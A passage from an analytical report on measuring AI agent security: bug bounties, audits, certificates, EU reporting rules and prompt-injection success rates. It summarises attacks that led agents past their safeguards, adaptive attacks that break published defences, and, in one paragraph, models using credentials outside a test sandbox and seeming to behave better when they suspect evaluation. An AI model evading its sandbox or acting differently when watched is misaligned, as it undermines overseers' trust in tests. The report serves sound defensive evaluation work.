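On 2 November Meta published a fuller account of the Muse bounty. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* reports 64 valid findings from more than 630 submissions and about $1.2 million in payments. Meta described five of the findings:

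- a login check that exposed conversations and access tokens on test machines, for which it paid $300,000;
- a web page that imitated messages from Muse's own browsing tool and got the agent to do things its safeguards should have blocked ($90,000);
- text that slipped past a filter protecting one-time passcodes in email ($90,000);
- a flaw in the Android app ($50,000);
- a flaw in the Mac app's update mechanism ($1,000).

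This is much more than most hosted vendors publish, but 59 valid findings still have no description. The five awards total $531,000, so the other 59 earned about $669,000, an average of roughly $11,000. Companies don't usually pay that much for trivial findings, although a few large awards could account for most of the $669,000.

The largest award was for an ordinary software bug. The login check trusted requests that seemed to come from inside, which stopped being safe after a system migration. The flaw dates from about four months before the launch. Meta fixed it during internal testing, so the public heard about it roughly six months after the discovery. eWEEK points out that Meta hasn't disclosed how many test machines were exposed or whether it cancelled the tokens. For the imitation attack, Meta says its detectors now catch the original technique and 100 variations of it, but it gives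 no false-alarm rate, and no outsider has confirmed the result.

The figures can't show a trend yet, because they combine the private and public rounds, and the number of people searching must have jumped on 8 September. If Meta published the same figures every quarter, broken down by report date and severity, outsiders could do much of the analysis for Muse that they can do for OpenClaw. They could also track the share of valid findings that Meta describes publicly, now 5 of 64, or 8%. Customers with enough bargaining power should ask any hosted vendor for these numbers, along with the median repair time and the number of reports still open.

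### The AI Agent Index

Most agent vendors publish far less than Google or Meta. The AI Agent Index, a project by researchers at Cambridge, MIT, Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, records what developers disclose about their agents. According to Biometric Update's *Scramble is on to counter agentic AI gold rush with security, transparency*, the index's early 2026 update covered 30 agents. Twenty-five had no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and 23 had no published data from third-party testing. Only four had formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself.

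Leon Staufer, the lead author of the update, says many developers concentrate on the safety of the underlying language model and disclose little or nothing about the agent built on top of it, which he calls "a weaker form of safety washing". Testing the model alone wouldn't have found the Muse login flaw or the weaknesses behind the two OpenAI cases, which were in the software around the model, so a vendor's safety report on its model doesn't show that its agent is secure.

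The Index measures disclosure, so it can't show which of the 25 silent developers have tested thoroughly in private and which haven't tested at all. It works better as a set of questions to ask about the same vendor at two different times. If a company published no safety results at launch and publishes detailed ones a year later, it has become more open. But readers can't check its claim to have become more secure, because it published no earlier results to compare with the new ones.

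### Reporting duties in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) now requires some disclosure, though mostly to officials. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect the products' security. They report through a single online platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

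| Step | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround | Within a month of the fuller notification |

The Act covers hardware and software that companies supply on the EU market, including products on sale before the duty began. It applies to coding agents that customers install and to phone or desktop apps for hosted agents. If an app can't do its job without the maker's own servers, the Act covers those servers too. It generally doesn't cover an agent that people use only through a website, though other EU rules may require a large cloud provider to report serious incidents. The Act would cover Muse if Meta offered its apps in the EU.

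Open-source projects that nobody supplies commercially are mostly exempt. A foundation that supports such a project over the long term can count as an "open-source software steward", which has lighter duties, including reporting exploited flaws in software it helps develop. The OpenClaw Foundation may fit that description.

Very little of this reaches the public. The duty begins only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has used the flaw, so a researcher's discovery doesn't trigger it. As the researchers described them, none of the three cases above would have required a report, even if they had all happened after September. The manufacturer must inform affected users, and in some cases all users, but it can do that by email. ENISA adds a reported flaw to the European vulnerability database only if a fix or workaround exists, the flaw is publicly known, and the manufacturer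 agrees.

Outsiders can't look up whether a vendor has filed any reports. Customers can ask the vendor, and a refusal to answer would be worth noting.

From 11 December 2027, when the Act's main requirements take effect, manufacturers will have to publish information about the flaws they have fixed once an update is available, including a description, the affected product and the severity. In justified cases, they may delay publication so that users can update first. The number of published flaws in agents sold in the EU will probably jump around that date. If a vendor's count goes from zero to 30 in early 2028, the new rule may be the only reason.

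## Weighing audits, certificates and prompt-injection tests

A vendor that publishes few advisories may still point to an outside audit, a certificate or a low score in an attack test, as open-source projects also do. This may be the only evidence available to customers who can't read code. Each result describes one version under conditions that somebody chose, so showing improvement also requires an earlier result from the same kind of test.

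### Questions for any audit

In a security audit, specialists search a product for flaws for a limited time. In a penetration test, they attack a running copy of it. Nobody polices either term, so the label means little until the reader has answers to seven questions:

1. *Who paid?* The sponsor usually sets the scope and decides what the public sees.
2. *What was in scope?* Plugins, messaging adapters and prompt injection are easy to leave out of a review of an agent platform.
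3. *Which version did the auditors examine?* The identifier of a commit is best, because a month's name can cover dozens of releases.
4. *How much effort did they spend?* The answer should be in person-weeks and should name any AI tools.
5. *What did they find?* The causes of the flaws matter as much as the number at each severity.
6. *What did they retest?* Auditors sometimes check the repairs, and sometimes leave that to the vendor.
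7. *Is the full report public?* A vendor's summary can omit the scope, the effort and any flaw the vendor chose not to fix.

Penetration testers may attack a copy of the agent instead of the live product. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that attacking a live agent can trigger real actions or expose real data, so it advises testers to use an isolated copy that has its own passwords but still behaves much like the live product. A reader should ask how the copy differed, since an attack on a test agent with an empty mailbox and no plugins can expose little data and trigger few actions.

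These questions help distinguish different uses of the word "audit". ClawSecure's *OpenClaw Security Audit Finds 41% of Skills Have Vulnerabilities* is a press release about an automated scan of more than 2,890 add-ons ("skills"), most of them presumably not written by OpenClaw's maintainers. ClawSecure offers such scans as its product. The release also defines its 30.6% figure in two ways, as the share of findings that are high or critical and as the share of skills that contain such a finding. Without the full data, nobody can tell which one the company measured.

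### The Trail of Bits review of OpenClaw

In September 2026 OpenClaw published a recap of a review by Trail of Bits, a US security company whose engineers used OpenAI's Codex to help search the code. The engineers confirmed 24 flaws (2 high severity, 16 medium and 6 low), according to a machine-written summary on the news site ClawBeat. The fixes are in version 2026.8.1 and in 2026.7.33 LTS, a long-term support release for users who want fixes without frequent new features.

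The review was part of Patch the Planet, a programme that OpenAI runs with Trail of Bits to find and repair flaws in open-source software. OpenAI probably pays the engineers, though its launch announcement, *Patch the Planet* (2026), doesn't specify who does. SecurityWeek reported in February, when Steinberger joined OpenAI, that the company also gives the OpenClaw Foundation financial and technical support. Steinberger says in OpenClaw's April post that OpenAI supplies the project with computing for its models and that he runs a team inside the company called Claw Labs. So OpenAI backed the review, made the search tool, supports the product and employs its founder.

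The conflict of interest doesn't make the 24 flaws any less real. If anything, OpenAI gains from a long list, which advertises Codex. But it also gains when a project it supports looks safe, and "24 flaws, none critical, all fixed" suits both interests. The conflict matters most for the claim that there were no critical flaws, because readers can check the reported flaws but not whether anyone looked for others. Trail of Bits has a reputation to protect, which is some reassurance, but a public statement of what it examined would be more reassuring.

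The absence of critical flaws is also weaker evidence than it seems, because only 2.6% of the advisories that OpenClaw had published by the end of April were critical. At that rate, a batch of 24 flaws would contain no critical ones about half the time (0.974^24 ≈ 0.53). But only two of the 24 flaws (8%) were high severity, compared with 39% of the Gateway's advisories in April, and chance alone would almost never produce such a gap. It could mean that the worst flaws had become rarer, that Trail of Bits was stricter than the maintainers about what it rated high severity, or that its engineers spent their time outside the Gateway.

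ClawBeat's summary gives neither the version that the engineers examined nor the hours they spent. The usual offer under the programme, according to the page where Trail of Bits invites projects to apply, is one engineer for one week. The fixes first appeared in 2026.8.1, so the engineers probably worked on code from July or earlier. By the time of the announcement on 21 September, about seven weeks had passed, and at OpenClaw's average pace of 290 commits a day, developers would have made some 15,000 further changes. (The version number 2026.7.33 is also a warning for anyone who dates flaws by version, since July has no 33rd day.)

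The 24 flaws were reported in 27 private advisories, perhaps because some advisories were duplicates. Publishing them could add up to 27 to the project's advisory count. Some may already be among the CVE records of 26 September, and the credits in those records would show which ones came from Trail of Bits.

The summary states that the maintainers fixed all "actionable" issues, but some of the 24 may not have counted as actionable. It also doesn't mention a retest. Under Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits engineers often write the patches themselves, so a useful retest would come from someone else.

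Three causes recurred in the findings: permissions got lost when an agent passed a request through several steps, the software used more than one internal name for the same thing, and it checked one resource and then acted on another. Long-running tasks also kept their access after the owner had withdrawn it. The mismatch between the resource checked and the resource used closely resembles the weakness that Meged exploited in Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's agents. Twenty-four patches could leave all of these problems in place, so it would be worth counting later advisories with the same causes.

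Trail of Bits doesn't appear to have published a full report on OpenClaw. The public evidence supports the claim that the maintainers repaired a couple of dozen flaws that competent people had found. To support the claim that the product has become more secure, Trail of Bits would have to repeat the review with the same scope and hours.

### How quickly an audit ages

Trail of Bits also quotes an unnamed maintainer of another project who had commissioned an audit the year before. Many people had since searched the project's code with AI, but the Patch the Planet team still found "9 new vulnerabilities in just 4 days". The company chose which comments to print, so this is probably one of the more striking cases, but it is still a good reason to distrust a year-old audit.

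Developers may have added the nine flaws after the audit, or the auditors may have missed them. If the flaws were new, a project that changes slowly could rely on its report for longer. But a second maintainer says several audits and a large AI search missed flaws, some of them old, in obscure parts of the project. An audit can therefore go out of date even if the code doesn't change, because the next searcher has better tools. OpenAI's announcement has examples of both old and new flaws. Its models found a 23-year-old memory error in the OpenBSD kernel, and its researchers found five exploitable flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, three of which were only days old when they were found and fixed.

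Two audits of the same product are also hard to compare when the later one uses better tools. Mozilla has used successive versions of Anthropic's Claude models to search Firefox for flaws. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says that each round left fewer and subtler flaws to find. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures.

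The solution, as with capture-recapture, is to run the new tool on the old release too. But this comparison favours the vendor, because many of the old release's flaws now have public advisories, and a model that saw them in training will find them more easily. It is safer to leave out every flaw that was public before the model's training data ended. Memorisation may also partly explain why Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws in a benchmark.

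Finding flaws has also become faster than fixing them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that the programme's first week, in June 2026, produced hundreds of bugs in 19 projects, and 37 merged patches. The programme's running total, which later covered 72 codebases, looked like this:

| Status | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a patch | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch written, not yet accepted | 207 | 10% |
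| Patch accepted | 472 | 23% |
| All | 2,055 | 100% |

OpenClaw compares fairly well with the rest of the programme. Its 24 flaws are close to the average of about 29 issues per codebase, although the programme's total may include ordinary bugs. Its maintainers reportedly repaired everything they considered actionable, whereas fewer than a quarter of the issues across the programme had an accepted fix. Buyers should ask a vendor that announces an audit how many flaws it found and how many have been fixed, because the period between the audit and the last repair is the most dangerous one if the findings leak.

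### Two proprietary agents and no retest

Almost no public research examines whether the same commercial agent has become more secure between two tests. The closest is *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026), in which an IBM Research team describes two penetration tests it ran in 2025 on unnamed proprietary agents and promises to evaluate whether agent security has improved since.

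One product was an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub, finds the faulty code and proposes a fix. The testers had its source code and attacked an isolated copy. They found that someone with no access beyond opening a bug report could corrupt the proposed fix and run programs on the assistant's servers, which could reach stored copies of other customers' code. The developers had relied on a list of permitted commands, as OpenClaw did, and on the user's approval. They told the testers that a user who asks the agent to handle a report is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent".

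The other product let users build and publish their own chatbots, with tools that could run code. The testers found that this code ran in a poorly isolated container that could contact any outside server and held internal configuration data. Some files remained from one session to the next, so one customer might have seen another's. The developers of both products had relied on general-purpose cloud security. Intrusion monitoring missed the GitHub assistant's misbehaviour because it came from a trusted internal service.

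These results are evidence against the idea that closed development and formal review prevent elementary mistakes. But we can't estimate the industry's failure rate from two products that one team happened to test. The paper reports that the team disclosed the flaws promptly, but not whether the vendors fixed them.

To judge whether security had improved, Eykholt and colleagues analysed the design of a third product, OpenClaw, as of February 2026. They argue it is representative because proprietary agents often copy or derive from open-source ones. They credit it with many more defences than the 2025 products had, including containers, device pairing and lists of permitted users at several levels. However, the main session still ran outside a sandbox by default, so a misled agent could in principle change its own settings and switch off protections. They also found the permission rules so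 complicated that owners could easily misconfigure them.

OpenClaw's better design in February 2026 doesn't answer the question in the paper's abstract. OpenClaw differs from the two earlier products in purpose, owner and hosting, so its design can't show that either of them improved. Re-examining those two products with the same scope would answer the question, and the paper would be a good baseline if its authors or the vendors were willing to do that.

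In their list of OpenClaw's defences, they credit several components with formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof that the software has some stated property. They also note that the repository with the details had been removed, which is another reason to save copies.

### What SOC 2, ISO 27001 and agent certificates examine

Business customers often ask for certificates before anything else, and salespeople sometimes treat them as proof that a product is secure. Most certificates are based on an assessment of how a company is run. The assessor looks at controls, which are routine safeguards such as cancelling a departing employee's access, having a second person approve code changes, and keeping logs.

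| Document | What the assessor examines | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Whether an accounting firm considers the company's controls suitably designed on one date | Whether the controls work in practice |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Whether those controls worked over a period, often 6 to 12 months | Whether the agent resists an attack |
| ISO 27001 | Whether the company has a system for identifying and managing its information security risks | The security of any particular release |
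| ISO 42001 | Whether it has a similar system for managing AI | The same, and any measured attack success rate |
| AIUC-1 | Whether an AI agent meets a set of requirements written for agents, with some technical testing | Attacks outside the test set, and later changes to the agent or its model |

SOC 2 is a report rather than a certificate. The company describes its own system and lists its controls, and accountants give an opinion on them. The auditor may ask for evidence that the company commissioned a penetration test, but doesn't repeat the test. An ISO 27001 certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter checks each year.

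Audit reports and certificates have some value for hosted agents, where much of the risk lies in the vendor's own operations. The login flaw in Meta's Muse appeared after a system migration, and SOC 2 auditors typically sample how such changes are approved and tested. These documents are nearly irrelevant to a copy of OpenClaw on someone's laptop. Even a company that sells a hosted version of OpenClaw could earn a clean SOC 2 report while running a release with dozens of known flaws, if it followed its own procedures.

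The useful parts of a SOC 2 report are in the full text, which vendors normally share only under a confidentiality agreement. The system description shows whether the report covers the agent or only an older product. The report also lists suppliers whose controls the auditor didn't examine. For an agent, these may include the company that runs the language model and therefore receives the customer's emails and files. The list of exceptions shows which controls failed when the auditor sampled them. For ISO 27001, the equivalent check is to read the scope on the certificate and ask for the Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls the company has adopted.

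Type 2 reports from two successive years can support a claim of improvement, which a single report can't. If both reports cover the same controls and exceptions fall from nine to two, the company has probably become better run. But exceptions also fall if the company drops the controls that failed, so the two lists of controls need to be compared line by line. A new certificate is weaker evidence of improvement, because companies often get one only because a large customer asked for it.

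Certification schemes designed for AI agents add technical tests. One of them, AIUC-1, comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also deals in insurance for AI agents. This gives the company a reason to keep the standard strict, because an insurer loses money if its standard is too lenient, but as a young company it also needs customers who pass. AWS tells its customers that the usual baseline for penetration tests doesn't cover several agent-specific problems, including injections that spread between agents, tampering with an agent's memory and ways to bypass human approval, so testers have to add these themselves. What was tested matters more than the name of the scheme, so a customer with a certificate should ask which of these problems the assessor tested for, on which model and when.

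### Fixed and adaptive attackers

Prompt injection needs a different kind of test, because there is no faulty line of code for an auditor to find. Testers send many attacks and report the attack success rate, the share that achieve their goal. The easiest method is to reuse a fixed collection of attacks, which helps in judging change over time because the old and new versions face the same attempts. But developers can train a model against a known collection, and its score then improves much more than its resistance to new attacks. An adaptive attacker instead studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until something works or the budget runs out.

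*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and other companies, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The researchers attacked each defence with automated search that adapted to it, and also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the success rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. Two of the defences used extra instructions to help the model tell its owner's request from outside text. Attacks from an existing benchmark succeeded against these as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

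Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers very generous resources, and they say they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. A thief who sends bulk email won't spend days of computing on one target, so the 95% figure is a poor forecast of what an ordinary user faces. The defences were also research methods, whereas finished products usually combine several. But the paper does show that a near-zero score against old attacks is almost no guide to the score against a determined attacker. A vendor that quotes such a score should say which kind of attacker produced it.

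A product test from the summer of 2026 shows the same gap. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. The firm tested the versions available on 17 July with 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. According to the passage Willison quotes, none of the 720 attempts against three Claude models succeeded. Willison wrote that he "would love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) recounts that in late August the security researcher Johann Rehberger tried an attack designed for this product and succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample.

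Both results can be right. The commissioned test had several strengths. An outside firm ran it on named versions, with scenarios the vendor couldn't train on. It shows that auto mode resists a broad set of attacks. Rehberger showed that at least one route remained for someone who studied the product. His percentage isn't the product's failure rate, because he chose the route that worked. If Anthropic closes that route, the percentage for that attack could drop to zero while other routes stay open, as happened in the rounds with Novee.

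### The arithmetic of zero

Even within a single test, zero successful attacks doesn't mean the true success rate is zero. If that rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 100 attempts, this chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3%, so 100 failures in a row still allow a true rate of nearly 3%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives about the same limit, as it did for the sample of closed reports. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% at the same 5% threshold takes about 3,000 failures in a row.

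Small attack success rates also add up over repeated attempts, as with the threshold in OpenAI's bounty rules. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). An assistant that reads 100 emails from strangers a week gives an attacker that many chances.

For Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts, the shortcut gives an upper limit of 3/720, or 0.4%. That is too optimistic, because ten attempts at the same scenario are not ten separate pieces of evidence. If every repeat gave the same result, there would be only 72 observations and the limit would be about 4%, so the true limit is somewhere between the two. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic recorded no successful attack on its Opus 5 model in 129 browser scenarios. Counting each scenario once, for the same reason, gives a limit of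 2.3%. All these limits concern attacks like the ones in the test and don't apply to a case like Rehberger's.

Real attempts are rarely independent, and published figures show how far they depart from independence. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from Gray Swan, which tests AI models for safety.

| Attempts | Measured success against Opus 4.5 | Success if attempts were independent |
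|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured rate climbs more slowly because some situations are much harder to attack than others. If a third of the scenarios were immune, the rate could never exceed two thirds, however many times an attacker tried. The simple formula therefore overstates the success of repeating the same kind of attack, though it can understate the success of a person who learns from each failure. A buyer needs the rate at several numbers of attempts, because nobody can reliably calculate the rate at 100 from the rate at one.

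### Reading current figures

Vendors now publish attack success rates in system cards, the testing documents that accompany a new model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the chance, as of July 2026, that an attacker succeeds against Opus 5 within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
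|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |

The claimed improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is checkable because it compares two versions on one benchmark with a stated number of attempts. The test must also be large enough to distinguish a real improvement from luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 5.5% to 2.0%, a tester needs about 460 scenarios for each model. For a single attempt, the rate fell from 0.5% to 0.2%, and detecting that takes about 6,100 attempts per model. If a vendor reports a fall of this size from a test with 50 scenarios, the test is too small to establish that the product improved.

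OpenAI's result on this benchmark barely changed from GPT-5.5 (20.8%) to GPT-5.6 Sol (20.0%). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 found few failures when the attack came directly through the chat and more when it came through tools and outside content. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) shows the same pattern in the next generation, with OpenAI's robustness scores at 99.99% for direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones. Those scores mean failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%, a 287-fold difference. An agent that reads mail and web pages meets mostly indirect attacks, so the indirect score is the more useful one to request from a vendor.

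OpenAI's 97.13% robustness figure also can't be compared with a 2.0% attack success rate within 15 attempts. If OpenAI's figure is a rate per attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 35% of the time.

The environment an agent works in can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 prompt-injection attempts succeeded. When the same model operated a graphical desktop without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the figure reached 78.6% over 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 78.6% to 57.1%. A vendor could truthfully quote any of these figures for the same model, so a comparison with last year's score is fair only if the setting, safeguards and number of attempts are the same.

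Independent scores help keep a vendor from choosing only favorable results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of results on 17 benchmarks. The test items are private so that developers can't train on them, but this also means outsiders can't inspect them. In the first results, late in 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were the most resistant to prompt injection, with attack success rates of 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attempts, and Anthropic's models were close behind, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan says it funds these evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also works with the companies it rates and developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, though Nvidia's last place suggests that the collaboration didn't raise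 its score.

Public contests are another source of fresh attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes a month-long contest that collected 1.8 million injection attempts against agents running on 22 models. Gray Swan draws on such contests for its tests, which makes them harder to prepare for than an old benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so OpenAI trained a model to attack its other models automatically. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but a model trained against one attacker may only learn to resist that attacker's methods. A low success rate for GPT-Red would be more convincing if human contestants also had a low success rate.

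Test scores may also overstate a model's security if it behaves better when it detects a test. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often each model used passwords or files outside it. The share fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Part of that fall could be due to test detection, because Mythos 5.2's output expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than that of any other recent Claude model outside its own generation. Anthropic told Help Net Security that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic therefore also draws on monitoring during training, internal transcripts and outside testers, and a vendor that relies on a test score alone should explain why it doesn't use such evidence.

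A platform vendor has one more way to overstate its progress, because the language model usually comes from another company. Suppose testers run two releases of a platform with two models and get these (invented) attack success rates:

| | Last year's model | This year's model |
|---|---|---|
| January release | 12% | 3% |
| June release | 11% | 3% |

The vendor can announce that the success rate of attacks on its product fell from 12% to 3%, which is true for customers who changed both the platform version and the model. But the platform's own changes account for at most one percentage point of that drop, so a customer who keeps last year's model gets almost none of the benefit. OpenClaw lets its owner choose the model. With a gap like the one between 2.3% and 94.3% in Gray Swan's results, that choice could easily outweigh everything the maintainers did between January and June to resist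 prompt injection.
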